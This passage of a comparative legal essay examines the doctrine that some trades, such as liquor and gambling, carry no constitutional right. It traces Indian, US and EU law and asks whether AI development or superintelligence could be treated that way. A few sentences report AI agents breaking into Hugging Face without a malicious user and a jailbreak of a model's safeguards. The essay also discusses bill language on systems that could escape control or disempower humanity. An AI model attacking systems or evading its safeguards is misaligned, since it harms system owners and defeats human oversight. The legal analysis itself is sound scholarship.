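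Serious danger alone does not seem to be enough to remove a trade's constitutional protection. Indian judges have let hazardous chemical plants operate and made them pay for leaks under absolute liability, an Indian rule that allows none of the usual defences. In 2018 the Supreme Court restricted fireworks because of air pollution, but it weighed public health against the manufacturers' right to trade. The same year, in a dispute over health warnings on tobacco packets, the government asked the court to treat tobacco as *res extra commercium* (a thing outside commerce). The court let the warnings continue for the time being but did not classify tobacco that way.

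A government's moral disapproval isn't enough either. Maharashtra banned dancing in most bars in 2005, arguing that the bars exploited women and encouraged crime. In 2013 the Supreme Court agreed with the High Court that the ban violated the right to trade and the right to equality. So the category of unprotected trades has stayed fairly small, and legislatures had restricted its settled members, gambling and drink, for generations. A new industry such as AI development has no comparable history of restriction.

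### Does the doctrine confuse a right with its limits?

The best-known critic is Arvind Datar, a senior advocate, who wrote *Privilege, Police Power and "Res Extra Commercium"* (2009) for the *National Law School of India Review*. He objects to the Roman term partly on historical grounds, since the Romans did not use it for harmful goods. His more important objection is that Article 19 grants a broad right in one clause and lists the permitted restrictions in another. If liquor is dangerous, the danger is a reason to restrict the liquor trade under Article 19(6), perhaps to the point of a ban. Judges who use the danger to deny that the right exists bypass that clause and the state's duty to give reasons under it. The Supreme Court had made much the same point in *Narula* (1967).

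The judges defend this rule with Das's argument that, without it, murder for hire would be a constitutional right until someone banned it. *Khoday* adds that no right in Article 19 was ever unlimited, so it is artificial to imagine a complete right and then cut it down. There is also a case for leaving these choices to elected legislatures, which can judge better than courts how much gambling or drinking a society should tolerate.

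Das's argument works for crimes, but crimes hardly need a special doctrine, because no court would find a ban on contract killing unreasonable. The argument works less well for liquor. The judges in *Khoday* called the liquor trade inherently harmful but, in the same list of propositions, allowed states to run it at a profit and auction licences. A state that sells liquor can give reasons for the rules it imposes on other sellers. Datar's version would probably change few results, because most restrictions on liquor and gambling would survive a test of reasonableness. But governments would have to produce their evidence, and the Madras High Court's ruling against Tamil Nadu suggests they would sometimes lose.

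Other lawyers worry about the effects of *Junglee Games* and *Gameskraft* outside gambling. A commentary published by SCC Online argues that the two cases reopen questions of contract, property and federalism that had seemed settled.

### The challenge to the national ban

The next test is the case against the 2025 national ban on online money games, which took effect on 1 May 2026. Datar is one of the lawyers for the challengers. Supreme Court Observer reports that, besides the right to trade and the federalism argument, the challengers rely on the right to equality and Article 21, and argue that the Act gives the government too much discretion. Article 21 protects life and liberty, and Indian courts have read it to include a right to earn a livelihood.

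On 5 August 2026 Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justice Joymalya Bagchi agreed to give the petitions a final hearing and told the lawyers to complete their written arguments (SahilOnline, *SC to hear pleas challenging new online gaming law*, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December. The trade argument looks close to hopeless while *Junglee Games* stands, though a larger bench could revisit the doctrine. If the challengers win on federalism, each state could keep deciding whether to ban betting.

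## How have the United States and Europe placed trades outside ordinary protection?

The U.S. Constitution has no clause like India's Article 19(1)(g), which names a right to trade. American courts have protected businesses through more general clauses, chiefly the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of liberty or property "without due process of law". They have limited that protection by recognizing the police power, which lets states legislate for public health, safety and morals. In the late nineteenth century the U.S. Supreme Court relied on this power to treat lotteries and liquor much as Indian judges later did.

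### Lotteries, breweries and saloons

In 1867 Mississippi's legislature chartered a company to run a lottery for 25 years. In return, the company gave a university $5,000 and agreed to pay $1,000 a year plus half a per cent of its ticket receipts. The next year a convention drafted a new state constitution that banned lotteries, and in 1874 the attorney general went to court to close the company. The state admitted that the company had complied with its charter. The company argued that the charter was a contract, and that the federal constitution bars states from passing laws that undermine contracts.

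The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880). Chief Justice Waite held that a legislature cannot bargain away its successors' power to protect health and morals, so the charter was only a licence, which the state could withdraw when the public good required, "whether it be paid for or not". He thought lotteries demoralising however carefully a state regulated them, so better regulation would not have saved the company.

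Kansas went further in 1880, when its voters banned making or selling alcoholic drinks except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. Several brewers had built their works while brewing was legal, and the buildings and machinery were worth little for anything else. In *State of Kansas v. Walruff*, summarised by Oxford University Press, a federal judge held that the state could not shut down such a business without paying its owner. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that it could.

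Justice Harlan's opinion rested on the difference between taking property and forbidding a harmful use of it. A government must pay for land it takes for a road, but it acquires nothing when it stops a man from brewing beer, and he can still sell his building or use it for any lawful purpose. Kansas had also never promised brewers that the law would stay the same. Harlan concluded that a legislature could make brewing "a business in which no one may lawfully engage". But he said judges must strike down a law supposedly passed to protect health, morals or safety if it has "no real or substantial relation" to them.

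Some of Harlan's precedents did not involve vice. One upheld a Kentucky law against selling lamp oil that caught fire below 130°F, even though the oil had a federal patent. In another, a village near Chicago had destroyed a fertiliser company's business by banning loads of animal waste from its streets.

*Crowley v. Christensen* (1890) concerned a San Francisco saloon keeper who could not get a licence. The city required the consent of the police commissioners or, failing that, of 12 property owners on the block. A lower court thought this gave the commissioners and neighbours arbitrary power. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Field accepted that every citizen may pursue any lawful trade, but found "no inherent right" to sell liquor by retail, a phrase that Indian judges borrowed in 1954. Federal courts therefore could not review whether officials had used their licensing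 power wisely or fairly. This was harsher than the rule in *Khoday*, which protects Indian liquor sellers from discrimination.

### Compensation and free speech

The special treatment of liquor mattered more when American courts strongly protected other businesses. As late as 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let the state refuse newcomers a permit to make and sell ice, because it regarded the ice trade as an ordinary business. From 1937 the Court largely abandoned that kind of protection. It now upholds a restriction on almost any trade if the legislature could have had a rational reason for it. In 1955 it upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, though it accepted that the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases.

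An American legislature therefore rarely has to show that a trade is vicious or unusually dangerous before banning it. Specific constitutional rights give traders more protection, and later cases have restored some of these rights even to disreputable trades.

One ordinary protection is the right to compensation. David Lucas bought two seaside lots in South Carolina in 1986, intending to build houses, and two years later the state banned building there. The trial court found the lots valueless and awarded him more than $1.2 million. The state's highest court reversed the award, relying on the *Mugler* line of cases, which allowed states to ban harmful uses of property without compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), because almost any restriction can be described as either preventing a harm or conferring a benefit. The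 Court held that a regulation that removes all economically viable use of land requires compensation, unless the state's existing law of property or nuisance already ruled out the use.

The rule probably would not have saved the Kansas brewers. Justice Blackmun pointed out in his *Lucas* dissent that Mugler's brewery was not a nuisance at common law, so the exception would not have covered it. But the breweries had lost most of their value, not all of it. The *Lucas* majority also treated land as special and warned that owners of goods should expect that a new regulation might make them worthless, which weakens the position of a business whose main assets are equipment and stock.

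A separate question is whether a heavily regulated firm has anything to be compensated for. A shipping company sued when Congress set retirement dates for its oil tank vessels. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1998), the government argued that the company had no property right at stake, but the court refused to dismiss the case on that ground, calling the effect of heavy regulation "a matter of degree". The company eventually lost.

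Free speech gives firmer protection. Rhode Island banned advertisements of liquor prices, and a shop called 44 Liquormart broke the ban by printing the word "WOW" beside pictures of rum and vodka. The state argued that since it could ban liquor, it could also ban advertising it, and asked for looser rules for speech about "vice". The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban in *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* (1996). Justice Stevens's principal opinion rejected a vice exception, partly because a legislature could attach the label to almost any product that poses some threat to health or morals. Critics of the Indian gaming ruling have a similar worry about the label "betting". The Court also held that the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended national Prohibition and gave states broad powers over alcohol, does not override free speech. The protection has a large gap, however, because a state that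 bans the trade itself can also ban advertisements for it.

### Inspection without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment normally requires officials to get a warrant before they search business premises without consent. The Supreme Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, on the theory that anyone who enters such an industry knows to expect inspections. It first described the exception in a 1970 case about liquor dealers and has since applied it to gun dealers, mines and car junkyards.

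Since *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a junkyard, the government has had to meet three conditions to inspect a closely regulated business without a warrant. It must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, surprise inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion much as a warrant would. The Supreme Court applies this exception to the warrant requirement sparingly. In 1978 it refused to extend it to every workplace covered by federal safety law. In 2015 it refused to extend it to hotels, whose guest registers Los Angeles police wanted to see on demand. The court said that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public, and noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years.

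An industry can be subject to warrantless inspections without a long history of regulation. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the court said it would be absurd if a new industry with enormous safety problems, such as nuclear power, could never face such inspections merely because its regulation was recent.

### Atomic energy

A year after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which kept atomic energy out of private hands before a private industry could form. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissionable material, such as enriched uranium and plutonium, and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Private firms could still mine uranium ore but needed a licence to transfer it. Congress also barred patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material.

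The Act covered knowledge as well as property. Information about making weapons or fissionable material, or about using that material for power, was "restricted data" from the moment anyone produced it, even if that person was a scientist with no government connection. Anyone who passed it on in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

James Newman and Byron Miller, lawyers who helped draft the Act, called the result "an island of socialism" in a free-enterprise economy. Private companies still did much of the work, but as contractors. General Electric, for instance, ran the plutonium works at Hanford for the government. Congress also provided compensation for people who lost fissionable material or patents, whereas Kansas had refused to compensate its brewers.

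The monopoly over civilian uses lasted eight years. By 1954 other countries were building power reactors and American companies wanted to do the same. That year a new Atomic Energy Act allowed private firms to own and operate reactors under licence. The government kept its monopoly on weapons, and it owned the reactor fuel until 1964. Applicants had to meet safety standards, and the Commission had to refuse any licence that would endanger national security or public health. Firms under foreign control could not get a licence. Licences ran for at most 40 years, and in a war or national emergency the government could take back the fuel or run the plant itself, though it had to pay compensation. In 1957 Congress dealt separately with who pays for a nuclear accident.

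So the business moved from a state monopoly to one that private firms could enter by meeting published conditions. Congress had decided that private investment was worth having and that licensing could control the danger well enough, even if reactors had not become safe.

### Cannabis, a legal business and a federal crime

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I, the list for drugs with no accepted medical use, in 1970. Nearly every state has since allowed some medical use of marijuana, and 24 states and Washington, D.C., have removed criminal penalties for some recreational use. But federal law prevails over state law, so a state-licensed shop can still be committing a federal crime. Recent administrations have made little effort to prosecute such shops, and since the 2015 budget Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct states' medical programmes. The trade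 has suffered more from the indirect effects of being illegal than from prosecution.

**Tax.** Section 280E of the tax code denies deductions to businesses that traffic in drugs on Schedules I and II. Congress added it in 1982, after a court let a Minneapolis drug dealer deduct his expenses. Suppose such a business takes in $1 million, pays $600,000 for its stock and spends $300,000 on rent and wages. An ordinary company would owe 21% of the $100,000 profit, or $21,000. Under Section 280E, the business may subtract the cost of its stock but not the rent and wages, so it owes 21% of $400,000, or $84,000.

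**Bankruptcy.** American bankruptcy courts are federal, and a court-appointed trustee who sold a firm's cannabis would be breaking federal law. In 2015 an appeal panel upheld the dismissal of a bankruptcy case filed by a Colorado couple who grew cannabis under a state licence and rented space to a dispensary. They could neither liquidate nor repay their debts from income under court supervision, because either would have required the trustee to handle the proceeds of a crime. Some courts have been more lenient with landlords and others who do not handle the drug.

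**Banking.** Laundering the proceeds of drug crime carries up to 20 years in prison. Since 2014 the Treasury has told banks how to serve state-licensed cannabis firms, which involves checking the firms closely and filing suspicious activity reports. Many banks have chosen not to serve them, and much of the retail trade has been done in cash.

In April 2026 the federal government lifted part of this burden. The Justice Department (2026) announced an order by the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, moving marijuana sold under state medical licences and marijuana products approved by the Food and Drug Administration to Schedule III, which covers drugs with an accepted medical use. Section 280E no longer applies to these sales, and the Treasury plans to give relief for earlier years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana*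 (2026). Recreational marijuana stays on Schedule I. A shop that sells both kinds can therefore deduct the costs of its medical sales but not of its recreational ones, according to the Service's *Rescheduling Medical Marijuana* (2026).

To trade lawfully, medical marijuana firms must also register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). By late October it had approved more than 900 applicants in seven states, but it had rejected others in at least six states and Washington, D.C. (Angell, 2026, *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections*). Federal law still forbids registered firms from selling unapproved drugs across state lines. A registered firm probably has a better claim to bankruptcy protection and a bank account than it had a year ago, but courts and banks have not yet settled how much better.

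Both sides have sued over the marijuana rescheduling order. In September a federal appeals court rejected a request from a drug-testing trade group and a pharmaceutical company to suspend it (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*). In late November the court stopped the DEA from enforcing new restrictions on firms seeking registration (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules*). That ruling also suspended a 29 November deadline for firms that had applied on time, but left other DEA proceedings against applicants in place (Gilmore, 2026, *Court Pauses DEA's November 29 Deadline*). A separate hearing will help decide whether marijuana not covered by the order also moves to Schedule III.

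Congress put cannabis on a list, and other laws attached penalties to that list. When one official moved part of the trade to a different list, some of the penalties no longer applied. None of this required a court to rule on whether cannabis sellers have a right to trade.

### Banned drugs in the European Union

Under European Union law, a business in one member country may sell goods and services in another, and a government that restricts this must have a legitimate reason and act proportionately. Vice trades generally keep this protection. Since 1994 the EU's Court of Justice has treated lotteries as a service, so a country that bans foreign lotteries must justify the ban, though it often can.

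Illegal drugs are an exception. Marc Josemans ran a coffee shop in Maastricht, a Dutch city near the Belgian and German borders, where the authorities tolerated small sales of cannabis. The city's 14 coffee shops drew about 10,000 visitors a day, 70% of whom lived outside the Netherlands. The city ordered the shops to admit only residents of the Netherlands, and the mayor temporarily closed Josemans's shop after inspectors found non-residents inside. He argued that the rule discriminated against citizens of other EU countries.

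In *Josemans* (2010) the Court of Justice held that a coffee-shop owner cannot rely on free movement, or on the ban on discrimination, to sell cannabis. Every member country prohibits trade in narcotic drugs outside strictly controlled medical and scientific channels, and Dutch tolerance of small sales did not make them legal. The court could rely on this shared prohibition, so unlike the Indian Supreme Court it did not have to decide whether the trade was immoral.

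The shop also sold food and soft drinks. Josemans kept his ordinary rights for those sales, so the court applied the usual test to them. It still upheld the residents-only rule as a proportionate way to reduce drug tourism and the nuisance it caused.

A later case shows where the exception stops. France had prosecuted sellers of vaping liquid containing cannabidiol (CBD), a hemp compound that does not make users high. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that CBD was not a narcotic drug, although it came from the same plant species as the drug covered by the shared prohibition. Free movement therefore applied, and France would have to show a real risk to health to justify a ban.

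### Danger, vice and the security of the state

The main reasons governments have given for treating these trades differently include physical danger and vice. For dangerous trades such as lamp oil, mines and reactors, governments have usually set standards, required licences and sent inspectors, while letting careful firms carry on. For trades seen as vices, such as lotteries and saloons, courts have been readier to deny the right to trade altogether, even to honest operators. Drugs raise both concerns, and judges in the liquor cases likewise combined moral arguments with evidence of illness, poverty and crime.

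The third reason is danger to the state itself, which led to the most drastic treatment. In 1946 Congress took ownership of an entire technology, atomic energy, and much of the knowledge behind it. Congress acted quickly, without waiting for a long history of public disapproval, so a government worried about a new technology would find this precedent more useful than the liquor cases. But by 1946 the government had already paid for and built almost the whole atomic industry, so there were few private owners to compensate or fight. Private companies developed frontier AI, and a government following the 1946 example would have to take it from them.

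## Could AI development be declared a trade that nobody has a right to carry on?

No court or official body appears to have applied *res extra commercium* to AI development, so any answer is a guess about how judges would extend doctrines they developed for liquor, gambling and drugs. The label would matter most in India, where the government would then not have to show that a ban was proportionate. In the United States, Congress can already ban most trades if it has a rational reason, so a company fighting a ban on AI would rely mainly on specific rights such as free speech.

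### How frontier AI fits the existing tests

Frontier AI might be inherently harmful, which is one feature Indian judges look for, but it clearly lacks another, a long history of moral condemnation. No ancient code condemns it, the constitution does not mention it, and the Indian government subsidises computing power for Indian companies that build models.

Cryptocurrency is a closer comparison than rummy. In 2018 India's central bank told banks to stop serving cryptocurrency exchanges, which were a new and widely distrusted business. The Supreme Court struck down the order in *Internet and Mobile Association of India v. Reserve Bank of India* (2020). It treated running an exchange as a constitutionally protected trade and found the order disproportionate, partly because the central bank could not show that the exchanges had harmed any institution it regulated.

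The label would mainly affect Indian developers. Only Indian citizens have the right to trade, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would struggle to rely on it even without the label. Indian developers would still keep their separate right to free speech, which the state can restrict only on listed grounds such as national security and public order.

In the United States, a federal ban would easily pass the ordinary test for economic laws, especially after the break-ins of 2026. The government has already stopped a company from selling a model, without any ruling on the company's right to trade. In June 2026 it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic shut down access to both. Masnick, writing for the technology site Techdirt, reports that the trigger was a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had alerted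 the government. Anthropic has since put later Fable models on sale.

Opponents of AI have also gone to court without waiting for Congress. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze frontier development (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). An order in their favour would stop the companies' work because of its danger, but the court would not have to find that nobody has a right to do such work.

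The European Union's exception for illegal drugs depends on every member country banning them. No such shared ban covers frontier AI. The EU's AI Act lets companies sell general-purpose models and requires the makers of the most powerful ones to do more, such as test for serious risks and report incidents. The Act bans a few uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour or character. A company selling a banned scoring system would probably lose a free-movement argument, as the Maastricht coffee shop did.

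### The argument for removing protection

The argument for treating AI like a forbidden trade starts with the size of the possible harm. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, have called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. A draft bill on data centres quotes their statement (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, went further and called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

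If Scholz is right, AI development fits the doctrine better than liquor does. Most drinkers are not seriously harmed, and those who are have at least chosen to drink. An AI catastrophe would hurt people who had never used AI, and it might happen without a careless developer or a malicious customer. But Scholz's view is a prediction that other experts dispute, whereas Indian judges had generations of evidence about drinking and gambling.

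Supporters can also point out that governments have treated new technologies this way. Congress put atomic energy under state ownership within a year of Hiroshima, and Indian judges placed online rummy for money outside commerce. The gaming precedent is weaker because the judges were applying an existing category, gambling, which had been outside commerce since 1957. No such category exists for AI. The atomic model has drawn some interest in Congress, where a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the government prepare oversight options for extreme cases, including possible nationalisation, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

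Some developers have asked for strong government powers. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. A company that supports such a power can hardly claim an absolute right to train whatever it likes. But developers could keep a right to trade even if the government could block particular training runs, just as bakers keep theirs when an inspector can close a dirty kitchen. Amodei also opposes a general pause, and a large company may gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

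### The argument for keeping it

Each trade that Indian judges put outside commerce, such as gambling, centred on a single activity that people condemned. AI has no comparable single use. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes foundation models, the large models on which frontier AI systems are built, as "among the most general-purpose technologies ever devised". More than a billion people use AI, mostly for purposes that are not generally considered vices.

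Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, also stresses that much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer and its customers. He uses this point to defend negligence as the main rule for AI accidents, since a court deciding what care is reasonable can take those benefits into account. The point applies even more strongly to classing a trade as *res extra commercium*, because the court then does not weigh the trade's benefits at all. He also calls for regulation in which government or independent experts check developers' precautions in advance.

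In *Khoday*, the leading Indian liquor case, the court held that nobody has a right to trade in alcohol as a drink, but it continued to protect the trade in alcohol as a solvent. As a similar compromise, a court could withdraw protection from selling AI for hacking or weapons design and still protect the rest of the industry. This would work fairly well for a company that runs a model on its own servers and can refuse some requests. It would work badly for open-weight release, because people can use the same file for legitimate or harmful purposes.

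Much of the harm people fear from AI would come from criminals who misuse it, and the law does not usually treat a tool as inherently vicious because some buyers use it for crime. But this reasoning does not cover harm like the July break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents attacked without any malicious user.

The best reason not to class AI development as a trade that nobody has a right to carry on is that courts could uphold a ban without that label. If the evidence of catastrophic risk were strong, a total ban could pass a proportionality test, as Gujarat's ban on slaughtering cattle did. The label would matter only when the evidence was too weak to justify the ban, which seems a poor reason to adopt it for a technology whose risks are disputed. For frontier AI as a whole, the case against the label is clearly stronger.

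### Superintelligence as a narrower class

Limiting the class to the most dangerous systems would avoid many of these objections. On 23 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw a kind of AI, whereas strict liability bills would make developers pay for harm. It has little chance in the current Congress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that British lawmakers have a bill with a similar aim. British courts could not strike it down if Parliament passed it.

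The American bill has a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The ban covers building or deploying superintelligence, which the bill defines as a system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

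Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The ban's scope depends on how it defines a system's capabilities. The sponsors' summary, written before they introduced the bill, covered systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. That arguably describes models already on sale. Stanford's *AI Index 2026*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, reports that several models meet or exceed human baselines on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics. The sponsors then narrowed the definition to systems that do better than people in most domains.

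The more serious criticism is that the bill's separate list of "precursor" traits would ban AI that already exists. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points out that the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting past restrictions to hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models can do both.

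Schlangen's reading seems right. He also cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. A prosecutor could plausibly call that "greatly" accelerating. The ban on possession, read literally, might also cover a university that had downloaded a capable open-weight model. The sponsors might answer that they want to stop today's frontier companies, but the bill's separate pause would already do this until the new department had its rules in place.

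| Legal text | What it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's early summary | Systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be made to | Arguably covers models already on sale |
| Their bill, superintelligence | Systems that beat people in most domains, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | Somebody has to prove a capability before anyone has seen it used |
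| Their bill, precursor traits | Systems with any one of six traits, such as the ability to automate AI research | Covers current models, on the sponsors' own description |
| Their bill, temporary pause | Systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | Easy to apply, but a poor guide to what a model can do |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | Systems that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape control | Narrower, but the bill would assess such systems, not ban them |

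Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The September bill uses the term once and does not define it. The term would be hard to define because developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and no sharp line separates a helpful tool from a system that improves itself. A law could more easily forbid specific conduct, such as letting a system train its successor without a person approving each stage.

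In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib doubts that self-improvement is as likely as people assume, because an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems. He concludes that regulators should concentrate on other risks. But his argument concerns what an AI would choose to do, and a company could order its models to do the research anyway. Casar's proposal would address the company's decision.

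Other critics reject a ban on superintelligence altogether. The subtitle of Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* is "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." But legislators have done so. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings, although nobody is known to have cloned a person. A ban is most useful before an industry has customers and investors who would fight it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) opposes a ban that is permanent and that America adopts alone, but he accepts that a temporary pause, even one lasting years, may be necessary, and he wants an AI agency.

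Building superintelligence, narrowly defined, is a much better candidate than frontier AI development for a trade that nobody has a right to carry on. A system able to disempower humanity resembles a biological weapon, which governments ban private people from making for any purpose. But unlike a weapon, the system might also cure diseases. A legislature might well conclude that the danger outweighs this benefit, and it could ban the system on that ground without a court first deciding that nobody has a right to build it.

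### Code and model output as speech

Even if developers had no right to their trade, the First Amendment would still protect their speech, as the Supreme Court held for liquor sellers in *44 Liquormart*. Developers could argue that writing and publishing code is speech, and that a model's output is too.

The argument about code comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the American government treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that his source code was speech because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The full court withdrew the opinion to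 rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the court never reheard it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, and said judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

These cases help a researcher who publishes a training method much more than a company that trains a model. People read source code to learn from it, but nobody reads billions of weights for their ideas, and the *Bernstein* panel said it was not holding that all software is expressive. A judge would probably treat a large training run as conduct. Under the usual test, a law that burdens speech only incidentally must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and burden speech no more than necessary. A pause on training runs above a set amount of computing would have a good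 chance of passing. A ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend, because publication is closer to ordinary speech.

Courts have barely begun to consider whether a model's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, saying she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

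Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that AI output is nobody's communication. He reasons that a model is not a person with rights, and that its developer builds a system that can produce almost any text but does not know or intend what text it will produce in a particular conversation. Users have some right to receive the text, but Salib thinks this gives weaker protection, which would leave room for safety laws. Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, takes the opposite view in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026). He argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that the alternative is to let the government decide what AI may say. First Amendment experts also disagreed on the question at a Vanderbilt Law School debate in November, which Lensing describes in *Silicon Speech* (2026).

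Salib's argument is strongest for a developer that takes little interest in what its model says. It is weaker for a company that writes a long document describing the character and values it wants its model to have and then trains the model to follow it, because that looks more like editing. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that laws about the contents of such documents would raise First Amendment problems.

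The dispute over output matters more for laws against particular kinds of content than for a ban on superintelligence, which concerns what a system can do rather than the opinions it expresses. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Nudification is probably the AI business closest to the old vice trades, but Masnick and Gellis's site Techdirt, which condemns the tools, still called the law badly overbroad and probably unconstitutional.

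American courts have enforced AI companies' constitutional rights, with mixed results. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk, after it refused to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. A federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another under a different law. Thomas Lee, a law professor at Fordham, argues against recognising constitutional rights for frontier AI companies in government contracts, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Judging by his title, the argument covers only contracts, so it would not support a general ban on the companies' business.

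### Freedom of research and of business

A ban on research would raise harder problems than a ban on building systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to superintelligence, also want to stop research into more efficient AI algorithms. They worry, in If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?*, that if people could one day train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, a ban would become more intrusive and easier to evade. They note that a single 2017 paper set off the current generation of language models.

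The practical argument is reasonable, but publishing a scientific paper is much closer to the core of free speech than running a data centre. The nearest American precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge, relying partly on the atomic secrecy law, temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Other publications then printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional.

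In the European Union, the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research in Article 13 and the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. It binds EU institutions, and member countries when they apply EU law. Any restriction on these rights must be provided for by law, leave the essence of the right intact and be proportionate. A European ban would therefore need the kind of evidence that an Indian government does not have to provide when a trade is classed as *res extra commercium*.

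The Court of Justice has protected academic freedom more firmly than the freedom to conduct a business. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), it held that governments may interfere with business freedom in many ways for the public interest, and upheld a rule that made a broadcaster with exclusive football rights let rivals show short clips for little or no payment. In 2020 it ruled against a Hungarian law that had driven most of the Central European University's teaching out of Budapest, partly because the law infringed academic freedom. The AI Act also exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research. A university barred from studying superintelligence would thus have a stronger claim than a company barred from selling it, whose claim would be fairly weak.

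### Compensation

A ban would destroy a lot of value, and American companies would seek compensation. The brewers of Kansas got none, and the later rule that protects owners whose land a regulation makes worthless gives little help to firms whose assets are mainly equipment. A frontier developer's chips and buildings would keep some value because other businesses could use them, but its model weights might become worthless immediately.

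In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that a pesticide company had no claim over data it submitted after the law had allowed the government to use them. By the same logic, a developer that started a training run after Congress passed a ban would have a very weak claim, while one that had trained its model years earlier would have a better one.

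Whether the government owed compensation would also depend on what it did with the weights. Sanders and Casar want the new agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedars that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying them for the value of the cedars. Destroying a dangerous model would be similar. Taking a model for the government's own use would be more like a 2015 case, in which the Court held that the government owed raisin growers compensation when it demanded part of their crop. Nationalising AI the way the US nationalised atomic energy would therefore probably cost the government far more than a ban.

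### Vagueness

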